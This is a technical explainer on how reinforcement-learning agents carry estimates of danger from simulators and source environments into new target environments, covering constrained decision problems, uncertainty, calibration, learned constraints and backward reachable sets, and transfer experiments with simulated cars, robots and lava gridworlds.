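# Estimating danger in a new environment from experience in other environments

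## What it means to transfer an estimate of danger

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body, learns by trial and error. If errors in a new environment (the target environment) would have serious consequences, engineers first let the agent make them in simulators or harmless tasks (the source environments). The agent then carries a risk estimate into the target environment, in the form of a label for unsafe states, an expected cost, or a probability of future failure.

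*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares an agent with experience of other environments to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car. She does not yet know how sharply the car brakes, how it responds to the steering wheel or how wide it is. But she has driven other cars, so she keeps her speed down, takes corners wide and watches what the car does. Within minutes she is driving normally. A self-driving car in a new country would need similar caution based on past experience, as would a planetary rover that has practised only on Earth. Without it, the machine would have to discover what is risky while learning the task in the new environment, where mistakes do damage. The question is whether an agent can use varied past experience to judge what is dangerous in a new environment.

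### The constrained decision problem

A state describes the situation at one moment. In a simulated driving task that Zhang and colleagues use, the agent observes the car's position, velocity and steering angle. An action is what the agent does, here a choice of speed and steering. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or its probabilities, from the current state and action. The reward measures progress. In this task it rises as the car nears its goal, with a bonus of 100 on arrival. The cost measures harm separately, for example 1 whenever the car touches the edge of the road and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

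With these pieces As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, state the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_p(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_p(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$, $C_p(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is a budget. Both totals discount later steps by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Because cost and reward are counted separately, the agent cannot offset a collision by arriving early.

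The budget limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. Without discounting, if an episode ends at the first contact with the wall, the total cost is 0 or 1 and its expectation is the probability of a crash. A budget of $d = 0.01$ then allows one crash in a hundred episodes. If the episode continues after contact, a car that scrapes along the wall for twenty steps incurs a cost of 20. A policy that does this once in a hundred episodes has the same expected cost, 0.2, as a policy that touches the wall for a single step in every fifth episode.

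Most of the difficulty comes from the dynamics, denoted by the subscript $p$. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both reward and cost under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. The agent can measure its expected cost in a simulator as often as it likes, but the constraint applies to its expected cost under the target environment's dynamics.

A state can also be dangerous before any failure has happened. The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as a car touching a wall. The unavoidable-failure set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube, contains the states from which no available action can prevent failure. For example, a car might be travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, with no room to swerve. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it stops after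 6.25 metres. With brakes half as strong, it needs 12.5 metres, so a crash is already unavoidable. An agent that had learnt only where the walls are could not tell the two cases apart, because the wall is in the same place in both.

### Free failure first, costly failure later

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent first pretrains in several source environments, where a catastrophic state generally does not end the episode. It then adapts to the target environment, where a catastrophe ends the episode at once. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same two phases but also gives the agent different access in each. In the simulator, the agent can sample the outcome of any action in any state, including states close to a crash. In the real world, it can only run a policy from the start and record what happens. Near-failures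 are therefore easy to sample in the sources and, if all goes well, almost absent from the target data.

In the strict, zero-shot version of this setting, which As and colleagues study, the agent has no contact with the real environment before deployment and must satisfy the constraint from the first moment. In the other version, the agent can adapt using a little target data. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is an early statement of this second version, without a safety constraint, in which the agent combines source experience with a small number of target interactions.

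Researchers who allow data from the target environment disagree about how much failure to accept while the agent collects it. Ni and Kamgarpour require every policy that the agent tries there to satisfy the constraint. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also requires safety in every episode, though it tolerates mediocre performance during learning. Zhang and colleagues are more lenient, counting the catastrophes during adaptation and trying to keep the number low.

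The stricter guarantee requires stronger assumptions. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the target comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that a single policy satisfies the constraint in all of those tasks with a margin. Zhang and colleagues deliberately place most of their targets outside the training range. Their agent learns to balance poles of length 0.4 to 0.8 and is then tested on poles as long as 2.5. In the driving task, it trains on cars up to 0.1 wide and is tested on one 0.2 wide. No theorem covers these out-of-range targets, which are closer to the rover's situation.

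*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* gives a weaker condition, that any transition possible in the target must have a nonzero probability in the source. A simulator whose tyres never lose their grip fails this condition for every icy road, because it lacks the skids that are needed to estimate danger there.

### Four ways in which the target can differ

A change in dynamics is the most familiar case. In robotics, it makes up much of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real system behave. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) traces the change to simplified contact and friction, robot limbs that bend, parts that wear, and batteries, which simulators rarely model. A battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which reduces motor torque. A legged robot that recovers from a stumble in simulation may therefore lack the force to do so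 in reality, especially when working near its limits.

Aljalbout and colleagues separate this gap between environments from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's results in simulation and in reality. A robust policy can keep the performance gap small even when the simulator is wrong, but a policy can also widen it by exploiting the simulator's mistakes to score very well in simulation. Their measure of the dynamics gap averages over the states and actions that occur in the real system. This is a limitation for safety, because a simulator could match ordinary driving closely and still be badly wrong in the rare seconds before a crash.

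The layout may change while the physics stays the same, as when the same car drives down a new street with walls and obstacles in different places. Or the set of unsafe states may change. Suppose the state records the position of the car's centre, which is 0.06 from the edge of the road. A car 0.1 wide is still within the road, but a car 0.2 wide is already over the edge. A change in rules can also change the set, for instance if an operator decides to count wheels on the kerb as a failure.

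Finally, the task may change. A new destination sends the agent into states it seldom visited before, even though the brakes and walls are the same. It also changes what the agent does next, so a probability of failure based on the old behaviour no longer applies.

One of these differences can change several formal components of the problem. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists six components that can vary for a simulated running robot, from the range of its joint torques to the number of steps it may take. Following Feng and colleagues, Ni and Kamgarpour define the distance between two tasks as the largest of their differences in reward, constraint, starting states and transition probabilities. This distance has no separate term for layout, because moving a wall can alter several of the four at once. Zhang and colleagues likewise let one hidden variable, such as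 the width of a car, determine both the dynamics and which states are unsafe.

Taking the largest difference suits safety because a single badly mismatched state and action is enough to make two tasks far apart. But if two deterministic simulators place the car even one millimetre apart after the same action, the transition term already reaches its maximum of 1. The Wasserstein distance, which As and colleagues use instead, grows with how far apart the outcomes are.

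### Randomness, ignorance and how to measure them

An agent in a new environment can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. The first is randomness in the environment, or aleatoric uncertainty. Loose gravel may throw a car to the left or to the right, and even perfect knowledge of the car and the road would not let the driver predict which. The second is the agent's ignorance of something fixed, or epistemic uncertainty. The driver of the rental car doesn't know how hard the brakes grip, but she can learn much of this by gently pressing the pedal once. She can leave extra room to allow for either kind of uncertainty, but gathering information reduces only the epistemic kind.

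The usual way to detect a lack of knowledge is to train an ensemble of models and measure how much their predictions disagree. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained five neural networks to predict the next state, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network outputs a probability distribution, which represents the randomness, and the disagreement among the five represents the lack of knowledge. If five such networks were trained only on slow driving, they might all predict a stopping distance of 6 to 7 metres for a car at 10 metres per second, but their predictions might range from 40 to 90 metres at 30 metres per second. That wide spread is a warning that the higher speed is outside their training data.

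Domain randomization gives an agent experience of many environments by training it in simulations whose parameters are drawn at random, for example with a new tyre friction for every episode. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. The hope, according to *AgentRobustBench* (2026), is that the target environment will then be less likely to fall outside what training covered. That paper applies the idea to software agents that use tools, where temporary errors from a web service take the place of faulty motors.

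Breadth of this kind has two limits that matter for danger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that adaptation reaches only the parameters the designer chose to vary. An average over many environments can also hide the bad ones, according to As and colleagues. Suppose a policy never crashes in nine simulators and always crashes in the tenth. If a crash has a cost of 1, the average cost is 0.1, which satisfies a budget of 0.1. But if the target resembles the tenth simulator, the true cost is 1.

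*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a simple example to show that more data does not always reduce uncertainty. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In region A, every observation is a fair coin flip independent of the bit, while in region B, every observation equals the bit. A learner that collects data only in region A remains completely unsure about region B, however much it collects, but a single observation from region B would reveal the bit.

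Transfer closely resembles this example. Ten thousand more hours on simulated dry roads will not reveal how the target car behaves on ice if nothing about the dry roads depends on that behavior. A small share of relevant data helps little. In a noisier variant of the example, if a fraction $\eta$ of the observations comes from region B, the learner needs on the order of $1/\eta$ observations before its uncertainty falls appreciably. Young also proves that an ensemble can fail to detect this uncertainty. Under some forms of training, the members converge on the same prediction, so their disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. Under others, their disagreement reflects only the random numbers with which training began.

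Young's constructions are deliberately stark, and in real environments one region usually provides some information about another. Still, the constructions show that agreement within an ensemble is not, by itself, evidence that the agent knows the target. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports the more common view that agreement between predictions indicates a reliable model, but adds the condition that the model must have enough capacity to represent the dynamics.

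### Three standards of success

Claims that an estimate of danger "transfers" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to test is that one method fails less often than another. Zhang and colleagues report the cumulative number of catastrophes for their cautious planner, CARL, and for several alternatives. They also report reward, which is necessary because a car can avoid crashing by never moving. But a method can do better than the alternatives and still be unfit for use. With poles of length 1.5 and above, nearly all the methods failed in every adaptation episode, and CARL's advantage was largely that it failed later.

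A second standard is whether the estimate ranks more dangerous actions above less dangerous ones. The usual tool is the ROC curve, which plots the share of failures that an alarm catches against the share of safe cases in which it goes off, as the alarm threshold varies. A related measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe cases that an estimator classifies correctly at one threshold; guessing scores 0.5. *SEVI* (2026), a study of robot learning, tested safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate the discounted probability of future failure after a given action. When conditions changed in a USB plug insertion task, an older type of critic had a balanced accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the new method.

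The most demanding standard is calibration. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) define it for robot safety as the requirement that events forecast with probability $p$ occur in about a fraction $p$ of cases. They also warn that calibration tends to break down when conditions shift, as they do between source and target environments.

Good ranking does not bring calibration with it. Consider an invented estimator that divides every true probability of a crash by ten:

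| Action | Crashes that occur | Estimated probability | Crashes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gentle turns | 10 (1%) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1,000 quick turns | 100 (10%) | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 sharp turns | 500 (50%) | 5% | 50 |

The estimator ranks the risks perfectly. Its ROC curve is also identical to that of an estimator with the true probabilities, because no strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts can change the curve, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. But the estimator predicts 61 crashes where 610 occur. An agent that refuses any action with an estimated risk above 2% will accept both the quick and the gentle turns, and will crash in 5.5% of the turns it accepts. With the true probabilities, it would accept only the gentle turns and crash in 1% of them.

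Conversely, an estimator that assigns every turn the overall average of about 20% is calibrated across these 3,000 turns but doesn't help the agent choose between them. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the two properties as fully independent for this reason.

Which property matters depends on the use. An agent that only wants the least dangerous of its options needs only a correct ranking. An agent that must keep within a budget $d$, or weigh a gain in reward against a risk, needs accurate probabilities. A wrong scale is easier to fix than a wrong ranking because, according to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), standard recalibration methods can correct the probabilities but cannot improve the ranking. In the example, multiplying by ten is enough. But finding that factor requires comparing forecasts with outcomes in the target environment, where outcomes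 are scarce and some of them are crashes.

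## Deciding which knowledge of danger to carry over

An agent can carry over knowledge of danger from a source environment in several forms. The failure set specifies which states count as failures. A model of the dynamics predicts what the agent's actions will do, but not which outcomes are bad. A value such as the probability of future failure combines the two. This value is the most convenient to carry over, because the agent can look up how dangerous its current state is without planning ahead, but it becomes wrong when either the failure set or the dynamics change.

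Let $F$ be the failure set, and let $q_\pi(s)$ be the probability that an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ ever enters $F$. Then

$$q_\pi(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in F,\\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,\, \pi(s))}\left[q_\pi(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next state $s'$ comes from the dynamics $p$, so the same policy and the same failure set can give different probabilities in two environments. Safety critics learn a discounted version of this quantity and share the dependence. The unavoidable-failure set also depends on $p$ and $F$, but not on the agent's current policy, because a state belongs to it only if every policy fails from there. For a car, this works out as follows:

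| What the agent carries | Brakes weaken | Wall moves | New destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure set | still valid | wrong | still valid |
| Model of the dynamics | wrong | still valid | still valid |
| Unavoidable-failure set | wrong | wrong | still valid |
| Probability of failure under the old policy | wrong | wrong | wrong |

### The same wall with weaker brakes

A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ stops after $v^2/2a$. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², and 50 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². Suppose the car is 30 m from a wall and has no room to swerve. In the source environment, where it can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop with 5 m to spare. In the target environment, where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it will hit the wall at 12.6 m/s or more whatever it does. The failure set is the same in both environments because the wall has not moved,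 but the unavoidable-failure set is larger in the target. Safety labels from the source would be wrong for every state between 25 m and 50 m from the wall at this speed, because they mark those states as safe when a crash is now unavoidable.

A fixed safety margin doesn't correct the label, because the size of the error depends on speed. At 5 m/s the stopping distance rises only from 1.6 m to 3.1 m, so two extra metres would be enough. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 extra metres. An agent that carried over both the failure set and a model with the braking rate as a parameter could correct the label at every speed by changing that rate from 8 to 4 m/s², once it had found out that the rate had changed.

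### Replanning and blocking

Carrying over the failure set is safe only if the agent uses it to replan, searching for actions that keep the car out of that set under the target's dynamics. A planner that accounts for the car's weak brakes starts braking 50 m from the wall. It takes less computation to check each action just before the agent takes it and block the action if the next state is in the failure set. But if the check looks 0.1 seconds ahead and the failure set contains only contact with the wall, then at 20 m/s it first blocks an action when the car is 2 m away, which is too late to stop.

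Blocking can work if the flags cover the whole unavoidable-failure set, because the car can then still avoid failure from the last unflagged state. But the flags must suit the car. A controller with flags from the source would let the car with weak brakes get within 25 m of the wall at 20 m/s before braking fully, and the car would still hit the wall at about 14 m/s.

Engineers often build such checks from a control barrier function. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) defines this as a function $B$ of the state such that some available action can always keep the system in the region where $B \ge 0$. A safety filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one the ordinary controller proposed. For the source car, one can take $B = d - v^2/16$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. At the edge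 of the safe region, $B$ stays at or above zero only if the car brakes at 8 m/s² or more, which is impossible in the target. Even if engineers give the filter the correct target dynamics, it will have no action to permit at that point, so the failure is visible, but 25 m too late.

Replanning requires knowing the target's dynamics and looking far enough ahead. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds with the strong brakes and 5 seconds with the weak ones, so looking 3 seconds ahead is adequate in the source but not in the target. In the target, the planner would accept a state 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, because the car covers only 42 m in 3 seconds of full braking. The car would then be 3 m from the wall and still moving at 8 m/s, with 8 m needed to stop. A value function lets the agent avoid this long search, which is the main reason to carry one over despite its fragility.

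### What safe demonstrations reveal

In many tasks nobody can write down the failure set. An engineer may struggle to specify which terrain will flip an off-road vehicle, but can record a skilled driver who never flips it. Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from such safe demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion stands on it. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer route, and a learner that sees the expert give up reward can infer that something about the lower bridge is forbidden.

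The algorithm in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) makes this inference by alternating between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then trains a new constraint to separate the states that policy visits from the states the experts visit.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the loop recovers the unavoidable-failure set, $\text{BRT}(F)$, rather than the failure set, $F$, which is the part of the knowledge that would survive a change of dynamics. They start from a lemma that two experts pursuing the same objective have exactly the same optimal policies if one must never enter $F$ and the other must never enter the larger set $\text{BRT}(F)$. An expert who entered $\text{BRT}(F)$ would end up in $F$, so anyone who avoids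 $F$ also avoids $\text{BRT}(F)$. The converse holds because $F$ lies inside $\text{BRT}(F)$.

The two sets therefore cannot be distinguished from safe demonstrations alone. A good driver with strong brakes is never 20 m from a wall at 20 m/s. The recordings do not show whether the driver avoids that state because it is itself forbidden or because it leads to a crash.

Qadri and colleagues' theorem then says what an ideal learner does with this ambiguity. It requires an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the expert's actions are, while never violating the constraint. The learner starts with no constraint at all, can choose any function of the state as its new constraint, and finds the best one exactly. That best function is

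$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each policy visits state $s$. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the expert never visits a state that the learner does visit, the score is infinite. The entropy term makes the unconstrained learner visit every state, and makes the expert visit every state outside $\text{BRT}(F)$. The infinite scores therefore mark exactly the unavoidable-failure set, after a single round of the loop.

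The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the expert visits every safe state. Demonstrations from many tasks make it more plausible, because the theorem then requires only that each safe state appear in the demonstrations for at least one task, provided the tasks share the same states, dynamics and constraint. Where the demonstrations miss many safe states, the learner errs towards caution. Yang and Sibai point out that if an expert departs from the expected route for reasons unrelated to safety, the learner marks the unvisited states as unsafe.

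The lemma also needs an expert who guards against the worst allowed disturbance, such as the strongest wind. Qadri and colleagues count a state as unavoidable failure if that disturbance can force a failure from it, whatever the agent does. A driver who counts on calm weather could pass through such a state unharmed, which would make it look safe in the data.

To see whether an imperfect learner behaves in the same way, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car whose state is its position and heading. The car has to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1 at a nominal speed of 0.6, while disturbances push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version can change its speed and its turning rate by up to 1.5, and a non-agile version by up to 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can back away at 0.9, just faster than the strongest diagonal push of 0.85, while the non-agile car can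 back away at only 0.1.

For each car, Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals and ran the multi-task algorithm. They also computed the true unavoidable-failure sets on a grid with 200 points in each of the three dimensions. The true set was close to the obstacle for the agile car and larger for the non-agile car, and the learned constraints resembled the true sets for both. They suggest that earlier studies missed the distinction between the obstacle and the unavoidable-failure set because those studies commonly used agile systems, in which the two nearly coincide. The test covers a single three-dimensional simulation with three random seeds, so support for the general claim comes mainly from the proof.

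### Carrying a learned constraint to another system

Qadri and colleagues examine what happens when an agent uses a learned constraint that already contains the dynamics of a different source agent. They consider systems that differ only in how strongly they can act, so a less agile system always has a larger unavoidable-failure set. They assume that the new agent optimises its policy under its own dynamics, subject to the transferred constraint. They draw their conclusions from comparing the sets rather than from training policies.

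Transferring the constraint from a very agile system to a less agile one loses nothing. The very agile system can avoid failure from any state outside the failure set, so its unavoidable-failure set is the failure set itself. By the lemma, a less agile agent that plans to avoid the failure set finds the same policies as one that plans to avoid its own unavoidable-failure set.

A constraint learned on a less agile system is too cautious for a more agile one. For example, a constraint learned with brakes of 4 m/s² forbids driving at 20 m/s when the wall is 40 m away, although a car with brakes of 8 m/s² could stop with 15 m to spare. In a narrow space, this excess caution can rule out every route.

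The remaining case is transfer from a moderately agile system to a non-agile one. Under the assumptions of Qadri and colleagues, the set that the new agent ends up avoiding equals its own unavoidable-failure set, although they class this case as too cautious as well because the first set contains the second. The two are equal because every state that the source could not survive is also one that the weaker target could not survive. An agent that stays outside its own unavoidable-failure set forever therefore never meets the transferred constraint, and loses nothing by obeying it. In the braking example, if the car with weak brakes must stay out of every state with $d < v^2/16$, its best plan is to brake to a halt at the wall, which it must start doing at $d = v^2/8$. At 20 m/s that is 50 m, the same distance it would need if only the wall were forbidden.

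This gives a simple condition for any set $C$ that an agent carries into a target:

$$F \subseteq C \subseteq \text{BRT}_{\text{target}}(F).$$

If $C$ satisfies the condition and the agent replans under the target's true dynamics, the agent loses neither safety nor performance. If $C$ omits part of the failure set, the agent may plan a route through that part. If $C$ includes states from which the target system could recover, the agent may be needlessly cautious. The condition does not protect an agent that only blocks flagged states. To protect such an agent, $C$ must contain the target's whole unavoidable-failure set.

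### Removing the source's dynamics

Qadri and colleagues propose a way to recover the failure set itself. Experts would demonstrate the task under several different dynamics, the learner would infer a constraint from each, and the final constraint would forbid only the states that every inferred constraint forbids. They leave this intersection to future work and do not test it, but its strengths and weaknesses can be derived from the definitions.

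With perfect learning, every constraint contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. The intersection equals the failure set only if, for every state outside the failure set, at least one of the source systems could still escape. Adding more systems does not ensure this. For cars that brake at 4, 6 and 8 m/s², the intersection is just the set for 8 m/s². It would exclude a state 1 m from the wall at 20 m/s only if some car could brake at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity.

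Systems help more when they escape danger in different ways. Suppose one car brakes hard but can barely steer, while another brakes weakly but can turn sharply, and both approach an obstacle on a wide road. At 20 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, the first car cannot avoid it, but the second may be able to swerve around it, in which case the intersection of the two cars' unsafe sets excludes that state.

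Full recovery is seldom necessary for the target. By the condition above, the intersection only has to shrink until it fits inside the target's own unavoidable-failure set. It does so once every state the target can survive is also survivable by at least one source system. A single source at least as agile as the target is enough.

Errors in learning the constraints are a greater threat. Intersection is good at removing false alarms, because a safe state that one group of experts never visited may appear in another group's demonstrations. But it also discards any real danger that even one constraint misses. If each of ten learned constraints independently misses 5% of the failure set, their intersection keeps only about 60% of it. In practice the misses would probably overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but engineers would still need to check the result against known failures before relying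 on it.

Another approach is to model the dynamics explicitly. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) fit a dynamics model to the expert's recorded transitions, then look for a constraint that would make the expert's behaviour optimal under that model. If engineers know the form of the constraint, such as a circle of unknown centre and radius, the method estimates the missing numbers. The paper also analyses how much errors in the learned dynamics distort the estimated constraint.

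The lemma still applies, since the same demonstrations are optimal for both sets. The known form resolves the ambiguity, because a circle in space cannot represent a danger zone that grows with speed. For constraints of unknown form, Zhang, Chou and Chiu train a neural network. They use the learned dynamics to generate variations on the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treat these as evidence of what the expert had to avoid. In the braking example, one such variation would brake a second later and pass through states where the car has not reached the wall but can no longer stop, so the network would probably flag part of the unavoidable-failure set again.

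### Costs that moved between robot bodies

Several experiments have transferred a learned constraint from one simulated robot to another with good results, which seems to conflict with the warning from Qadri and colleagues. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from demonstrations by Ant, a four-legged robot with 113 state dimensions. The true rule, hidden from the learner, was that the robot must not go below $x = -3$. They then trained two new agents under the learned constraint, a copy of Ant with two legs disabled and a simple robot called Point. Point earns reward by circling the origin at a distance of 10, a path that would take it deep into the forbidden region.

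Both new agents reached the level of an expert, according to training curves averaged over five seeds. Agents given constraints from two simpler learning methods also committed no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, because the learned constraints forbade too much. Counting violations alone would not have shown this. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers with a different learning method and ten seeds, again reporting training curves. Their method did slightly better than that of Anwar and colleagues.

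Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give numbers. They learned a cost from safety feedback on Point's behaviour, froze it, and used it to train a legged robot called Doggo from scratch. For comparison they trained Doggo with the true cost. Averages over three seeds were:

| Doggo's task | Cost used in training | Return | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
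| Circle | true | 2.69 ± 0.24 | violations in 0.63 ± 0.09% of steps |
| Circle | learned with Point | 2.00 ± 0.27 | violations in 0.18 ± 0.05% of steps |
| Goal | true | 1.45 ± 0.06 | total cost 40.86 ± 4.80 (budget 40) |
| Goal | learned with Point | 1.20 ± 0.26 | total cost 37.31 ± 6.77 (budget 40) |

With the transferred cost, Doggo was at least as safe on average, but its return was 26% lower in Circle and 17% lower in Goal. The Goal results overlap within their errors. The Circle results suggest some excess caution, which the form of the feedback may explain. In Circle, the evaluator labelled a whole episode unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. The learner flags any state that occurs more often in unsafe episodes than in safe ones, so it would flag a harmless state near the boundary that appears in 300 unsafe episodes and 200 safe ones. With long episodes, the cost therefore depends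 again on the source robot's habits and dynamics. In Goal, the evaluator labelled single steps, which removes this bias and identifies the failure set directly.

The choice of inputs largely made these transfers possible. Chirra and colleagues excluded Point's own velocity and acceleration from the cost and kept only sensor readings of goals, boundaries and obstacles. For the transfer to Point, Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint on Ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. Leaving out velocity makes the inputs compatible, but it also narrows what the constraint flags. A constraint based only on position can flag a place only if the experts never go there at any speed. If the demonstrations include slow cars driving right up to a wall, only the wall itself stays flagged. Removing velocity has much the same effect as the intersection that Qadri and colleagues propose.

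The broken Ant needed no such change of inputs, but it was less agile than the robot that supplied the constraint, and transferring a constraint to a less agile robot does no harm under replanning. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* gives a related reason for practical success. Its experiments recovered the true constraint when the learner searched a sufficiently restricted class of functions, although the paper does not guarantee recovery in general. The theorem from Qadri and colleagues instead assumes that the learner can choose any function of the state.

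Restricting the inputs can leave a learner unable to represent some constraints. For example, one of the single-task experiments in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* uses a speed limit of 0.75 for Ant, which a learner given only position could not represent. Most of these tests also used simple rules. Baert and colleagues note that current benchmarks often use constraints on location, and that few involve the states of several objects at once.

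Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, tested more complex rules. In one task, a robot carries an object on a tray and must not let it tilt by more than 15°. In others, it must keep a set distance from a wall or press on a surface with enough force. Their method first infers everything the expert seems to value, then attributes as much of it as possible to the task and treats the rest as the constraint. After training on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, it carried new objects successfully in up to 89.1% of simulated trials. Success rates for Anwar and colleagues' method and two other methods fell sharply with the new objects, which suggests that their constraints included parts of the original task. A real robot arm trained with the bar also carried a T-shaped object without large tilts.

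This is consistent with Qadri and colleagues' results, because in their transfers between bodies the new agent trained under its own dynamics. The transferred cost specified what to avoid, and Doggo learned from scratch how its legs moved and how early it had to turn away from an obstacle. That training involved many violations, which are harmless in a simulator. Jang and colleagues even built a motorised device that put a fallen object back on the tray within 17 seconds. Where the first fall would do serious damage, the agent has to do the same learning in a simulator or a model that already resembles the target, so the problem of unknown dynamics returns.

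### When the failure set itself changes

So far we have assumed that the failure set stays the same between environments. This does not hold when the new car is wider, as in the driving test of Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, because a wider car touches the edge of the road at positions that were safe for a narrower one. An agent that carries over the narrow car's failure set can therefore plan a route that scrapes the edge, even with a perfect model of the wide car's motion.

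Taking the intersection makes this worse when the cars differ in width, because it flags only the states that are unsafe even for the narrowest car. The union is the cautious choice here, since it flags every state that is a failure for at least one car. An engineer who combines constraints from varied sources therefore has to know whether they differ because the cars move differently or because different states count as failures, and may not be able to tell which from the constraints alone.

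Better features can remove part of the problem. If the agent records the gap between the car's bodywork and the edge, failure occurs at a gap of zero for cars of any width. But even when a feature carries over, its threshold may not. Jang and colleagues set a limit of 15° for all objects in the tray task. If the real aim is to stop objects from falling over, the right limit depends on their shape. A uniform block four times as tall as it is wide topples at about 14°, so a robot that kept to the learned limit could still tip it over.

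## Choosing source environments: how many, and what should vary

An agent can learn only the dangers that occur in its source environments. Their designer has to decide how many to make, what should differ between them and by how much, and whether the agent can observe the differences. The agent also has to fail often enough in these environments to learn what leads to failure.

### Lava on unseen maps

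*Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests how safety depends on the number of source environments. Each environment was a map of 5 by 5 cells with walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for entering the lava. Either event ended the episode, and so did running out of time after fifty steps. After training on 1 to 1,000 maps, the agent had one attempt at each unseen map, with no further learning. Kenton and colleagues counted entering the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

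Their standard agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each action. After training on 1,000 maps, it performed almost perfectly on those maps but still entered the lava on some unseen ones. Kenton and colleagues give the catastrophe rates only as curves, averaged over nine training runs. In the harder version of the game, where the agent at first sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it, the plot's scale for unseen maps ends at 9%, so the worst rates were roughly one map in ten. Agents that saw the whole map from the start solved more of the unseen maps but entered the lava about as often.

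Two changes made catastrophes rarer without eliminating them. The first was to use an ensemble of nine networks with different random starting weights and take the action with the highest average estimate. In one example, a single network gave its highest estimate to a step into the lava, but the average of all nine favored a different action. The second was to add a classifier, trained on recorded actions, that blocked any action with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 50%. The agent then tried its next best action, and the episode ended if the classifier blocked them all. With more than 100 training maps, the agent with the classifier solved fewer unseen maps than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked safe actions.

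The maps differed only in their starting layout. They all had the same dynamics and rewards, so the 1,000 maps were formally 1,000 starting states of one decision problem. The test maps also came from the same distribution as the training maps. The remaining catastrophes therefore occurred in about the easiest form of transfer, with no change in dynamics such as weaker brakes or a wider car. The experiment did not measure how many more catastrophes such a change would cause.

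### Why delayed danger is harder

The Oxford machine learning group behind the study (OATML, 2019) ran a second experiment in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through levels containing lava. The group trained ensembles of five agents on different numbers of levels, including 10 and 200. This time, averaging the agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

Their explanation is that the danger in CoinRun is delayed. About five steps can pass between a jump and a landing in lava, and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. On the small maps, the fatal move comes immediately before the lava, so a blocker only has to recognise lava in the next cell, which looks much the same on every map. In CoinRun, whether a jump is fatal depends on the agent's speed, the distance to the lava and the height of the landing, and a small set of levels contains only some of the combinations.

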